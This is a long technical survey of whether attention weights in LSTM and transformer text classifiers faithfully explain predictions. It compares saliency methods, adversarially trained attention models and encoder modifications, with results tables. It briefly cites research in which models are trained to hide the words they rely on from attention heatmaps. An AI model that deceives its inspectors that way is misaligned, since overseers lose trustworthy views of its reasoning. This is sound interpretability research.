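One alternative is to compare the scores instead of the ranks. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) gives the example "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Two methods give "great" by far the highest score, 1.00 and 0.80, but rank the other six words, which score between 0.01 and 0.06, in opposite orders. Kendall's τ is −0.43, while Pearson's r, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, is 0.99. Pearson's r has the opposite weakness, since a single large score can determine the result,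 but it depends mostly on the words that stand out in a heatmap.

Agreement can also be measured on only the k most important words. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes several such measures by Krishna and colleagues, including the proportion of top-k words that two methods share and the proportion that also have the same rank. Jain and Wallace thought agreement might be strong for the top words, but saw no obvious way to choose k. The overlap expected by chance grows with k, since two random selections of 5 words from 20 share a quarter of their words on average, and two selections of 10 share half. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) chooses k separately for each text, based on how the scores are distributed, and finds less disagreement as a result. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation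 Disagreement* (2024) notes that several earlier studies reporting consistent disagreement had not considered the effect of k.

### What leave-one-out importance misses

Redundancy also affects leave-one-out importance. When "great" and "liked" are each enough for a positive prediction, removing either one changes the output little, so both rank low. An attention layer that highlights them would disagree with this ranking, even though both words support the prediction.

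Leave-one-out importance also depends on the direction of the change when the output is near 0 or 1. At an output of 0.01, deleting a word changes the probability by 0.009 if the deletion lowers the logit by 2, but by 0.017 if it raises the logit by only 1. Words that support the prediction can therefore rank above words that are stronger evidence against it.

Jukić and colleagues compared several saliency methods, which score each input word by its importance to the prediction, and unexpectedly found that the methods agreed least on texts the classifier had learned easily. On SST, Pearson's r averaged 0.24 for texts that the model classified correctly at every stage of training, against 0.36 for texts it got right only about half the time. They hypothesize that easy texts contain so much redundant evidence for the correct class that small changes hardly affect the output, leaving the methods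 little to measure. Jain and Wallace's comparison may therefore be least informative for the confident predictions where alternative attention weights are easiest to find.

### Disagreement among other methods

Weak agreement with attention is a problem for attention only if other methods agree with each other. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, tested this with the LSTM classifier of Jain and Wallace and with DistilBERT, a small transformer. They trained each model on five datasets and compared attention with LIME and four other methods on 500 test texts per dataset:

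- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient at points along a straight line from a neutral baseline input to the real one, then multiplies it by the difference between the two inputs.
- DeepLIFT compares the activations inside the network with those for a reference input.
- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP build on these two methods to approximate Shapley values, which divide the output among the words according to a fixed set of rules.

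Because DistilBERT has many attention layers, Neely and colleagues combined the layers' weights into one score per word, using a method called attention rollout. Across all models and datasets, the mean τ was 0.27 among the non-attention methods and 0.17 between those methods and attention. These averages exclude pairs in which one method is based on the other.

The two models differ greatly, which the averages do not show. The next table is calculated from their results for LIME, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, the three methods that do not build on one another. MNLI is another inference dataset, and the Quora task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates.

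| Dataset | LSTM: attention with the three | LSTM: the three with each other | DistilBERT: attention with the three | DistilBERT: the three with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| SST | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MNLI | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Quora | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| SNLI | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

In the LSTM sentiment classifiers, the three methods agree well with each other and less well with attention, as Jain and Wallace found. SNLI is again the exception. In DistilBERT, the three methods agree so little that, on four of the five datasets, they agree more with attention than with each other. Low agreement in that model is therefore not evidence against attention alone. *Let's Agree to Disagree*, a 2024 study of text summarisation, also reports a case in which attention is not the outlier. Of the methods it compared on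 the news dataset XSum, attention and DeepLIFT had the most similar rankings, with a Spearman correlation of 0.64.

Even the high agreement in the LSTM classifiers is uncertain. Jukić and colleagues used the same type of model and found a mean τ between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT of 0.28 on IMDB and 0.35 on SST, whereas Neely and colleagues had found 0.73 and 0.87. The two studies used different word embeddings and may have differed in other ways, such as the baseline inputs. If the lower figures are typical, two respected methods agree no better than attention and gradients did in the 2019 results.

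Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging explanations by how well they agree with each other. This practice assumes there is one ideal ranking, but several rankings could each summarise a different part of what a model does. When two words together make a contradiction, for example, it is unclear which is more important. A follow-up paper, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), shows heatmaps of an SST sentence in which nearly all the methods highlight "technically", yet the average τ is 0.01.

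Jukić and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a single trained model can have only one correct importance ranking for each decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. This holds only if both methods are meant to measure the same thing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore treats disagreement as informative only when, among other conditions, the methods use the same baseline and the same definition of what removing an input does to the output. By that standard, the disagreement between attention and leave-one-out importance shows that they are different quantities, which the mathematics of the LSTM already implies.

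Methods with the same aim can also disagree. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, but their mean τ on DistilBERT was between 0.04 and 0.18. At least one of them must have approximated the values poorly there, unless they used different baselines.

### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova question why researchers want to use attention as an explanation. They argue that in most of the debate, the goal is to give a model developer a faithful account of which input words mattered most for a prediction. Saliency methods exist for this purpose. They usually follow the computation from the word embeddings to the output, while an attention weight describes one step, after the encoder has mixed information from different words. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients, since they could use the gradients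 as the explanation instead.

The convenience of attention weights does not change the researchers' conclusion. Attention weights need only a forward pass through the model, but the gradient takes just one line of code and one additional backward pass. Leave-one-out importance takes more computation because the model has to run once for every word.

This advice is harder to follow because saliency methods disagree. Bastings and Filippova endorse no particular method, and in DistilBERT the ranking depends largely on which one is chosen. They also acknowledge that deleting words can produce inputs unlike the training data, that some methods give unreliable results, and that one number per word cannot show how words interact. Neely and colleagues cite a study by Camburu and others in which LIME and SHAP tended to rank a word that contributed nothing as the most important.

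These problems do not undermine Bastings and Filippova's main argument. Leave-one-out may be a poor general measure of importance, but it correctly measures how deleting a given word changes the output. An attention weight also has an exact meaning, but it describes a hidden state's share in an average rather than a word. Someone who wants to know about words should first decide which question to ask, then choose the method that answers it. They still consider attention's role inside a model worth studying, and accept that a heatmap may help people with other goals, such as finishing a task faster.

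In *Reading Why*, Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak (2026) tested explanations by what they predict about the model instead of by their agreement with one another. They trained small transformers for natural language inference and deleted the word that each method ranked first. In a standard transformer, deleting the top word according to Integrated Gradients changed the answer in 31% to 32% of sentence pairs. In their own design, which allows an exact calculation of Integrated Gradients under certain fixed conditions, the figure was 44%, but plain gradient × input reached 43%. Leave-one-out importance did better still, as expected in a test that deletes single words. For 47% of the pairs, no single deletion changed the answer, so even a perfect ranking would have failed on them.

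Tongloy and colleagues also found that the attention weights of their own model, which does not use a softmax, matched the words human annotators had highlighted about as well as Integrated Gradients scores did, but explained the model's answers less well. Attention weights can still be used to build a better measure. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a predictor on them to estimate the effects of removing parts of a language model's input, although it does not capture interactions between tokens.

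## Training a whole model to attend differently

Wiegreffe and Pinter found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing but challenged the experiments with replaced attention weights for two reasons.

One objection is that Jain and Wallace's experiments separate the attention weights from the trained parameters that compute them, although this connection is the reason for thinking that a heatmap explains anything. They found alternative weights, but no model that would produce them. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, add that nobody would rely on such weights as an explanation, because the model never outputs them.

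The per-instance search also has much more freedom than an attention layer, because it chooses attention weights for each review independently, whereas the layer has to use the same parameters for every review.

Their other reason is that a second explanation does not make the first one false. Even if many sets of weights give the same prediction, the trained attention layer still produces one of them, and the heatmap shows which one.

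A model that produces very different attention weights by itself would address the objection that the alternative weights were detached from the model, but it would leave open whether an explanation has to be unique.

In their slides on the paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter set three conditions for attention to count as a faithful explanation. The classifier should need attention to perform well, attention should be hard to manipulate without changing the predictions, and the weights should still be useful outside the model that produced them. They tested each condition on bidirectional LSTM classifiers and, in a fourth experiment, measured how much attention varies between ordinary training runs.

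### Classifiers with equal attention weights

To test whether the classifiers need attention, Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained them with all attention weights fixed to be equal. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. They commented that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and left both news datasets, AG News and 20 Newsgroups, out of their later experiments. They kept SST, which they considered borderline.

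This test shows what an architecture needs for a task, which can differ from what a particular trained classifier depends on. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, trained the same kind of classifier with learned attention, then made the attention weights equal without retraining. The table's last column gives their results, and the other figures come from Wiegreffe and Pinter. Losses are in F1 points, on a scale of 0 to 100.

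| Dataset | F1 with learned attention | F1 when trained with equal weights | Loss | Loss when equal weights replace learned ones after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 6.9 | F1 falls to 0 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 3.9 | 21.6 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.4 | 2.3 |

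A classifier trained with equal weights loses much less accuracy than one whose learned attention is removed after training, as in the similar comparison by Vashishth and colleagues. The difference is large on 20 Newsgroups, where a classifier trained without learned attention can tell baseball from hockey almost as well, but one trained with it loses nearly 10 points when it is removed. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore have a good reason to set aside AG News, where both losses are small, but that reason is weaker for 20 Newsgroups.

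### Different attention from different random seeds

Two training runs of the same classifier usually start from different random parameters, set by a number called the seed, so their attention heatmaps may differ even without an adversary. Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how much difference is normal by training eight models from different seeds and comparing their attention with the original model's.

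On SST, attention was surprisingly similar across random seeds. On Diabetes, it varied considerably for patients without the diabetes code, so the distant alternatives that Jain and Wallace found for these patients are less impressive. The variation fits the earlier observation that these patients' records contain no single decisive word.

Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, studied the same question with ten seeds, using Jain and Wallace's code and most of their classification datasets. They compared the 20% of words that received the most attention in each model and reported that, on average, 40% to 60% of these words differed between seeds. About 80% would differ between two random selections of that size, so the overlap was greater than chance but far smaller than someone reading a heatmap would expect. Diabetes was again especially unstable,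 and SST was among the most stable. In one example, two convolutional sentiment classifiers made the same correct prediction with high confidence while attending to completely different words.

These differences may not be a fault of attention, since Madhyastha and Jain found that gradient-based and LIME explanations also changed from seed to seed, with gradients following much the same pattern as attention. One likely reason is that the trained models work differently, in which case faithful explanations should differ too. Seed variation does mean that a heatmap cannot show what every classifier trained on the same data would rely on.

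### The loss function of the trained adversary

The trained adversary is a complete classifier with its own encoder, attention layer and output layer. Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained an ordinary model b, and then an adversary a to minimise this loss, summed over the texts in each training batch:

L = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

The first term penalises predictions that differ from the original model's. The second, weighted by the constant λ, rewards attention that differs from the original model's. The loss does not include the true labels, so the adversary learns to classify only by copying the original model's predictions.

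Wiegreffe and Pinter often set λ below 0.001, but even a λ this small can reward a large change in attention enough to matter, because the KL divergence has no upper limit. If the adversary puts all its attention on a word that had a weight of 0.00001 in the original model, the KL divergence is ln(100,000), or about 11.5. With λ = 0.0008, the reward is 0.009, so the change lowers the loss if it shifts the prediction by less than 0.009. If the loss used the JSD, which cannot exceed 0.69, the same λ would give a reward of at most 0.0006.

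The adversary computes its own attention weights, so the objection that no model produced them does not apply. Its parameters also have to work for every training text and carry over to unseen test texts.

### How far the adversaries moved

The next table gives the average attention distance (JSD), average prediction change (TVD) and F1 on the test texts, in that order. Wiegreffe and Pinter highlight the models in the third column, which have the highest F1 among those with a JSD above 0.4. These models use λ values from 0.0002 to 0.0008.

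| Dataset | λ = 0 | Highest F1 with JSD above 0.4 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.098 / 0.012 / 0.779 | 0.409 / 0.015 / 0.775 | 0.646 / 0.051 / 0.690 | 0.693 / 0.069 / 0.643 |
| Anemia | 0.056 / 0.008 / 0.936 | 0.481 / 0.017 / 0.942 | 0.576 / 0.030 / 0.938 | 0.693 / 0.086 / 0.872 |
| SST | 0.075 / 0.032 / 0.816 | 0.514 / 0.036 / 0.823 | 0.623 / 0.038 / 0.815 | 0.624 / 0.036 / 0.821 |
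| IMDB | 0.043 / 0.011 / 0.906 | 0.405 / 0.014 / 0.906 | 0.615 / 0.022 / 0.905 | 0.691 / 0.039 / 0.885 |

The highlighted IMDB adversary has a JSD of 0.405, a TVD of 0.014 and an F1 of 0.906, slightly above the original model's 0.902. The SST adversary has a JSD of 0.514, a TVD of 0.036 and an F1 of 0.823. A whole model can therefore learn to attend quite differently and still classify about as well as the original.

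Selecting the IMDB adversaries by F1 understates how much they can change the attention. With λ = 0.001, F1 is only 0.001 lower, but the JSD rises to 0.615, the same as if 89% of the attention had moved to words that previously had none. With λ = 0.01, almost nothing remains of the original heatmaps, yet F1 is still 0.885.

The adversary does much worse on Diabetes, where F1 falls to 0.690 at a JSD of 0.646 and to 0.643 when there is no overlap with the original attention. This result and a separate analysis by class both match Jain and Wallace's exception. In the analysis by class, Wiegreffe and Pinter found that attention was hardest to move for patients with the diabetes code.

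On SST, the JSD changes erratically with λ. Raising λ from 0.00052 to 0.000525 increases the JSD from 0.150 to 0.514, but raising it further to 0.000535 lowers the JSD to 0.420. A single SST adversary is therefore weak evidence of how far attention can move at a given λ.

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, trained adversaries with the same loss and got broadly similar results on IMDB, with a JSD of 0.482 at a TVD of 0.021. On SST, with the same λ as Wiegreffe and Pinter's highlighted model, they found the same TVD of 0.036 but a JSD of only 0.316. They also tested AG News, the dataset where classifiers need attention least, and found attention easiest to move there, with a JSD of 0.664 at a TVD of 0.009.

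### The curves of prediction change against attention distance

Wiegreffe and Pinter plot the adversaries for each dataset on a graph with attention distance on the horizontal axis and prediction change on the vertical axis. Each value of λ gives one point on a curve. A concave curve, which rises steeply at first and then flattens, means that predictions change quickly as soon as attention moves, so attention is hard to manipulate. If the curve is convex, staying low and rising only near the end, attention can move a long way with little change in predictions.

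Most of the curves are convex, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. On IMDB, for example, raising the JSD from 0.043 to 0.615 adds 0.011 to the TVD, and raising it by another 0.076, to 0.691, adds 0.017. On SST, the curve hardly rises, and a model with equal weights lies below it, so removing learned attention does better by this measure than training an adversary.

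The points for Jain and Wallace's per-instance search lie well below the curves, because the search finds distant weights with smaller changes in prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the search makes attention look considerably easier to manipulate than it is. They illustrate this with an IMDB text containing "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch". The original model, the per-instance weights and the trained adversary all give a positive score above 0.998. The per-instance search puts all the attention on one arbitrary word, but the trained adversary still gives several words a weight above 0.1.

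Part of the gap between the search and the curves is unrelated to attention. The search starts from the original model's exact prediction, whereas a trained adversary is a second network that copies the original imperfectly. With λ = 0, training does not reward the adversary for different attention, but its TVD is already 0.011 on IMDB and 0.032 on SST. Copying error of this size would account for about half the prediction change of the IMDB adversary with a JSD of 0.615, and for nearly all of the change on SST. How far each curve rises above its starting point is a fairer measure of how much different attention changes predictions.

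### Attention weights as guides for a word-level network

In the remaining experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter took attention weights from the model that produced them and used them in a simpler one. This word-level network passes each word's embedding through a small layer without any information from the other words. It then averages the results using weights that are fixed for each text, called guides. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new network for each kind of guide and used the same kind at test time. The network should classify well if the weights highlight words that are informative by themselves.

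The adversarial guides come from the adversaries with λ = 0.001, which are further from the original models than the highlighted ones. The last row repeats those adversaries' own F1 for comparison.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-level network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
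| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| Adversary's own F1 | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |

The word-level network performs better on all four datasets with the original LSTM's weights than with equal weights or weights it learns itself. With the LSTM's weights, it also outperforms an LSTM trained with equal weights, though only barely on SST. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that trained attention is not arbitrary and encodes some measure of word importance that does not depend on the model.

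This conclusion is limited because the guides depend on context. An LSTM computed them after processing the whole text, and it could, for instance, give "good" less weight when "not" comes before it. The word-level network then benefits from the context without processing it. A high F1 shows that the weights contain useful information about the text, but not necessarily that the highlighted words mattered most to the LSTM.

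The adversarial weights do much worse. On IMDB, they give an F1 of 0.700, compared with 0.905 for the original weights and 0.863 for equal weights. Since the IMDB test set is balanced, a classifier that called every review positive would score 0.665. On SST, the adversarial weights score 0.592, which is lower than this trivial classifier would score.

Weights that perform worse than equal ones must direct attention away from useful words. The loss roughly encouraged this, because it rewarded the adversary for avoiding words that the original model attended to. The original model's weights worked well as a guide, which suggests that many of those words were informative. The poor scores are therefore partly a result of how Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the adversaries.

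Anemia is the exception, with an F1 of 0.932 from adversarial weights and 0.931 from the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that a few telling words in the positive records make helpful attention hard to replace. They also note that the adversary's attention stayed closer to the original here, with a JSD of 0.576 against more than 0.61 on the other datasets. By the rule used above, the adversary would have left about 17% of the attention in place, compared with 7% to 11% elsewhere. Alternatively, these long records may repeat the telling terms, so that attention can move from one mention to another without becoming less useful.

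### Poor guides can still describe their own model

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that the adversarial weights are not an equally good explanation, because the word-level network cannot classify well with them. But the IMDB adversary has an F1 of 0.905 with the same weights. It does better than the word-level network because its encoder has carried information from other words into the hidden states it attends to.

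An LSTM could store its prediction for a review in the hidden state at the final full stop and give that position all its attention. A word-level network with the same attention weights would receive only the embedding of a full stop, which is the same in every review, so it would do no better than chance. The heatmap would fail the test even though it correctly shows where the LSTM's output layer gets its information.

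Wen and colleagues provide evidence that something similar happens in trained adversaries. They estimated the mutual information between hidden states and the model's output, which is how much knowing the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the output. They made one estimate for the most attended hidden states from all the test texts, another for the second most attended, and so on. In ordinary LSTM classifiers with additive attention, the ranks with more attention generally also had more mutual information. The agreement between the two orders, measured by a version of Kendall's τ that gives more weight to the top ranks, averaged 0.92 over all their tasks. On the classification datasets, the agreement was only 0.02 to 0.09 lower in the adversaries than in the ordinary models.

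The adversaries' attention therefore still follows the hidden states most informative about the adversaries' outputs. This result is an average over many texts, so it does not show that any single heatmap is right. Wen and colleagues also point out that their analysis covers only the hidden states and does not connect them to the words. An adversary's heatmap can be badly misleading about which words mattered even if it ranks the hidden states correctly.

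The word-level test is better at showing whether attention identifies useful words than whether attention is faithful to a particular model. Wiegreffe and Pinter's conclusion that trained attention captures something meaningful about words and labels is well supported, but it does not imply that an ordinary LSTM's heatmap shows how that LSTM reached its output.

### What a second model can show about the first

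The per-instance search kept the original model but replaced the attention weights it computes. The trained adversary computes its own weights, but its parameters differ from the original model's, so neither experiment shows one model producing two heatmaps for the same text.

Concluding that the original heatmap is unfaithful also requires assuming that two models with nearly the same predictions work in the same way, so that their different heatmaps cannot both be right. This assumption is doubtful, especially with only two classes. One model could rely on "disappointing" and another on "inarticulate", and both could classify the same review as negative. Gradient-based explanations also change between seeds, which suggests that the assumption often fails.

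Tutek and Šnajder raise a different problem, which is that an adversary that has to copy the original's predictions also has to copy its mistakes. They argue that this severely restricts the search by pushing the adversary towards the same patterns in the data and therefore towards similar attention. Models trained only to copy predictions (λ = 0) had attention very close to the original's, with a JSD between 0.043 and 0.098, which is consistent with this argument. An adversary trained on the true labels might find distant attention more easily. On IMDB, however, the adversary reached a JSD of 0.691 despite the restriction.

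They also object that a high JSD can't be used to tell a reasonable alternative explanation from a misleading one without knowing which words are relevant to the label. The word-level test provides some of this information. On IMDB and SST, the poor scores suggest that the adversaries moved much of their attention to words that reveal little about the label by themselves, not just to other good evidence.

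The adversaries show that a model can predict well without producing an informative heatmap. Pruthi and colleagues trained models to give little attention to words that the models demonstrably use, which is more worrying for anyone who uses heatmaps to check a model. Both studies had to reward such behaviour during training, so they show that it is possible but not how common it is in ordinary classifiers.

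### The dispute over exclusivity

Wiegreffe and Pinter first published their objections in a blog post. Jain and Wallace then revised their paper to address some of those objections. In the end, the two sides disagreed less about the experiments than the titles of their papers suggest.

Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that alternative attention distributions exist for LSTM models on some classification tasks, as Jain and Wallace had claimed. They write that this should give pause to anyone looking for a single true account of how a model links its input to its output. Jain and Wallace grant that their adversarial weights may be unlikely and that several explanations may hold at once. They also consider it subjective how strongly attention should correlate with other measures before people can rely on it.

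The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who defines an explanation as a plausible but not necessarily accurate reconstruction of a decision. They compare this to how people justify their past actions with a story that makes sense but may not match what happened in their brains. Under this definition, attention can be an explanation even when alternative heatmaps exist.

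Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the exclusivity requirement for explanation in Jain and Wallace's stricter sense. They write that if a model can produce very different attention weights for the same prediction, then analysing attention does not reveal the relationship between inputs and outputs. Their own adversaries therefore count against attention as a strict explanation if "a model" means an architecture that can be trained in different ways. If it means one set of trained parameters, the adversaries are other models and the requirement remains untested.

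They also defend a more modest use of attention. The weights show how a model averages its hidden states, which gives a partial view of its inner workings even if it does not explain the whole decision. This is true of any such classifier, whether or not alternative weights exist, but most people expect a heatmap over words to show much more.

Exclusivity can be a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that treating explanations as either faithful or unfaithful may set an unrealistic standard, and they recommend degrees of faithfulness instead. Tutek and Šnajder treat alternative attention weights similarly. They agree with Wiegreffe and Pinter that a prediction that stays the same when attention changes is not necessarily a bad sign. But they count it in favour of attention when predictions change easily, because fewer alternative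 explanations then fit the model's output.

Treating the question as a matter of degree also fits the differences between datasets. On Diabetes, classifiers lose 6.9 points of F1 without learned attention, and adversaries lose accuracy as they move away from the original weights. On SST, equal weights lower F1 by 0.9 points, and an adversary can move most of the attention with almost no loss of accuracy. AIhub's *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), which summarises Wiegreffe and Pinter's paper, therefore recommends testing attention separately for each model and task instead of giving a single verdict.

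## Encoders trained to keep each word's identity

Several results so far suggest that new attention weights leave predictions unchanged because an LSTM copies evidence into the hidden states of neighbouring words. Most of these results came from comparing recurrent encoders with simpler ones, which also differ in other ways. A more direct test is to keep the LSTM but discourage it from mixing information from different words. If copying is the cause, new attention weights should then change the predictions more.

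Tutek and Šnajder ran such a test in 2020, as did Mohankumar and colleagues. In 2021, Chrysostomou and Aletras left the encoder unchanged and gave each word in the vocabulary an additional score that does not depend on context.

### Tying hidden states to their words

Training a classifier rewards only the correct label, so an LSTM has no reason to preserve which word was at each position. Tutek and Šnajder suspected that this makes attention weights a poor guide to the words. They tried four separate changes to the bidirectional LSTM classifier:

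- Concatenation appends the word's embedding e_t to its hidden state h_t, so the attention layer averages both.
- A residual connection adds the embedding to the hidden state instead of appending it. Tutek and Šnajder report that it performs much like concatenation, so the next table leaves it out.
- Tying adds the penalty (δ/T) Σ ‖h_t − e_t‖² to the loss. The penalty grows as hidden states move away from their words' embeddings, and δ sets its strength.
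- The masked-word objective hides a random 15% of the words and trains the encoder to predict them from the hidden states at their positions, while it also learns to classify. The prediction layer reuses the word embeddings, so a hidden state has to resemble the embedding of the missing word.

The next table gives Tutek and Šnajder's results for additive attention, averaged over five training runs. Each cell lists the F1 score (0 to 100) with the model's own attention, the drop in F1 when they shuffle the attention weights, and the drop when they replace them with equal weights.

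| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Concatenation | Tying | Masked-word objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 / 14.1 / 9.8 | 91.3 / 28.2 / 25.0 | 91.4 / 43.2 / 39.7 | 91.5 / 66.0 / 76.3 |
| IMDB | 88.3 / 13.4 / 10.0 | 88.3 / 14.0 / 10.2 | 87.1 / 43.3 / 56.2 | 87.5 / 26.5 / 22.8 |
| Anemia | 92.4 / 22.4 / 21.6 | 92.8 / 22.2 / 19.3 | 91.3 / 27.6 / 31.4 | 89.7 / 37.7 / 35.0 |
| SST | 84.2 / 5.0 / 2.8 | 83.7 / 4.7 / 1.9 | 83.5 / 18.0 / 7.0 | 82.8 / 15.6 / 5.9 |
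| AG News | 95.9 / 3.9 / 2.3 | 95.9 / 2.6 / 1.5 | 95.0 / 14.6 / 3.3 | 95.2 / 6.6 / 1.5 |

On 20 Newsgroups, shuffling the attention weights lowers scores by 14.1 points for the ordinary classifier, 43.2 for the tied one, and 66.0 for the one with the masked-word objective, although all three classify about equally well with their own weights. Tying has an equally large effect on IMDB, but on the other three datasets neither tying nor the masked-word objective increases the drop from shuffling by more than about 15 points. On AG News, the masked-word objective increases that drop by only 2.7 points and slightly reduces the drop from equal weights. Concatenation makes little difference on any dataset except 20 Newsgroups.

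The changes lower F1 only slightly. The largest fall is 2.7 points, on Anemia with the masked-word objective, and most of the others are close to one point or less. However, Tutek and Šnajder tried several values of δ and report only the best-performing one.

The largest losses look worse than they are, because F1 measures only how well a classifier finds the positive class. A loss of 76.3 points on 20 Newsgroups leaves an F1 of about 15, but a classifier that labeled nearly every post as baseball could score this low and still be right about half the time. Less confident outputs alone can't explain the losses, though, because F1 depends only on which side of 0 each logit falls.

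With dot-product attention, tying again increased the loss from shuffling on all five datasets, for example from 6.5 to 20.0 points on SST. The masked-word objective was less reliable. It made the classifier slightly less sensitive to its attention weights on two datasets, reducing the loss from 6.5 to 5.4 points on SST and from 22.9 to 18.5 on IMDB.

Tutek and Šnajder also found that a shuffling test can mislead. With their software's default starting values, dot-product attention always converged to equal weights, and F1 stayed the same whatever they did to the attention. Shuffling equal weights changes nothing, so the unchanged F1 was not evidence about the hidden states. Larger random starting values for the query solved the problem.

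### What a single hidden state predicts

Similar token scores keep the output stable when attention moves, as the bound on the logit showed. Tutek and Šnajder measured how similar they are in trained classifiers. They gave each hidden state all the attention in turn, which produces the output σ(s_t), and averaged the resulting probabilities over texts that the classifier labelled correctly. An average near 0.5 means that the typical position is neutral, and a high average means that almost any position would give the same answer. These are the averages for additive attention:

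| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Residual connection | Tying | Masked-word objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.887 | 0.822 | 0.615 | 0.695 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.811 | 0.551 | 0.577 | 0.514 |
| SST | 0.712 | 0.685 | 0.586 | 0.630 |
| IMDB | 0.625 | 0.609 | 0.533 | 0.562 |
| Anemia | 0.568 | 0.547 | 0.531 | 0.515 |

In the ordinary AG News classifier, the average hidden state alone would give the correct class a probability of 0.887. This explains why shuffling its attention hurts its performance so little. The ordinary Anemia classifier has the lowest average probability and loses the most from shuffling. 20 Newsgroups is the only dataset where the residual connection lowered the average substantially and where concatenation made the classifier much more sensitive. Tutek and Šnajder plot an SST sentence for which, in the ordinary model, most words, including neutral ones, have nearly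 the same probability as the final prediction. Tying moves the neutral words' probabilities back towards 0.5.

These figures support the copying explanation better than Tutek and Šnajder's diagnosis that hidden states lose information about their words. The two researchers estimated the mutual information between embeddings and hidden states, which measures how much a hidden state reveals about the word at its position. On SST, for the most frequent words, it was 2.3 in the ordinary model, 5.1 with a residual connection, 4.9 with tying, and 3.7 with the masked-word objective. The residual connection preserved the word best, yet the closely related concatenation left the loss from shuffling at about 5 points, while tying and the masked-word objective roughly tripled it. A hidden state can evidently keep its own word and still contain the sentiment of the whole sentence, so shuffling matters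 only when the hidden states of neutral words stop supporting the prediction.

Adding LSTM layers tests the opposite change, since each layer can mix words together further. Shuffling lowered the ordinary IMDB classifier's score by 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two, and 1.4 with three. For the 20 Newsgroups classifier, the drops were 14.1, 5.6, and 0 points. Tutek and Šnajder call these experiments far from conclusive. The modified models also behaved erratically as layers were added, but the ordinary ones became less sensitive to shuffling on all four datasets tested.

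They also repeated the trained-adversary experiment. Adversaries trained to copy a model with the masked-word objective generally showed larger prediction changes for the same shift in attention, apart from one outlier on Diabetes. They report these results only as plots and draw few conclusions from them, because they object to making an adversary copy another model's mistakes.

### Hidden states that point in different directions

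Mohankumar and colleagues approached the same problem by lowering conicity, the average cosine between a text's hidden states and their mean. They built two LSTMs for this purpose. The Diversity LSTM has the usual architecture, but its training loss includes λ times the conicity of the hidden states, with λ = 0.5 on the classification datasets. The Orthogonal LSTM enforces the difference inside the encoder. If ĥ_t is the hidden state that an ordinary LSTM would compute and m_t is the sum of all earlier hidden states, it uses:

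h_t = ĥ_t − (ĥ_t·m_t / m_t·m_t) m_t

This removes the part of ĥ_t along m_t, so each new hidden state is perpendicular to the average of the previous ones.

Both methods worked as intended. On the eight classification datasets, conicity was between 0.46 and 0.77 in the ordinary LSTM and between 0.05 and 0.24 in the Diversity LSTM. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its fourth column is for a network that processes each word separately. The last column gives Pearson's r between attention and gradients, first for the ordinary LSTM and then for the Diversity LSTM.

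| Dataset | Ordinary | Diversity | Orthogonal | No context | Correlation with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 | 80.05 | 0.71 → 0.83 |
| IMDB | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.71 | 88.29 | 0.80 → 0.89 |
| Yelp | 95.60 | 95.40 | 96.00 | 92.85 | 0.55 → 0.79 |
| Amazon | 93.73 | 92.90 | 93.04 | 87.88 | 0.43 → 0.77 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 93.55 | 91.03 | 92.15 | 87.68 | 0.72 → 0.96 |
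| Drug-reaction tweets | 87.02 | 87.04 | 83.20 | 80.60 | 0.65 → 0.80 |
| Diabetes | 92.31 | 91.99 | 87.05 | 85.39 | 0.65 → 0.76 |
| Anemia | 88.54 | 90.09 | 90.17 | 88.27 | 0.63 → 0.72 |

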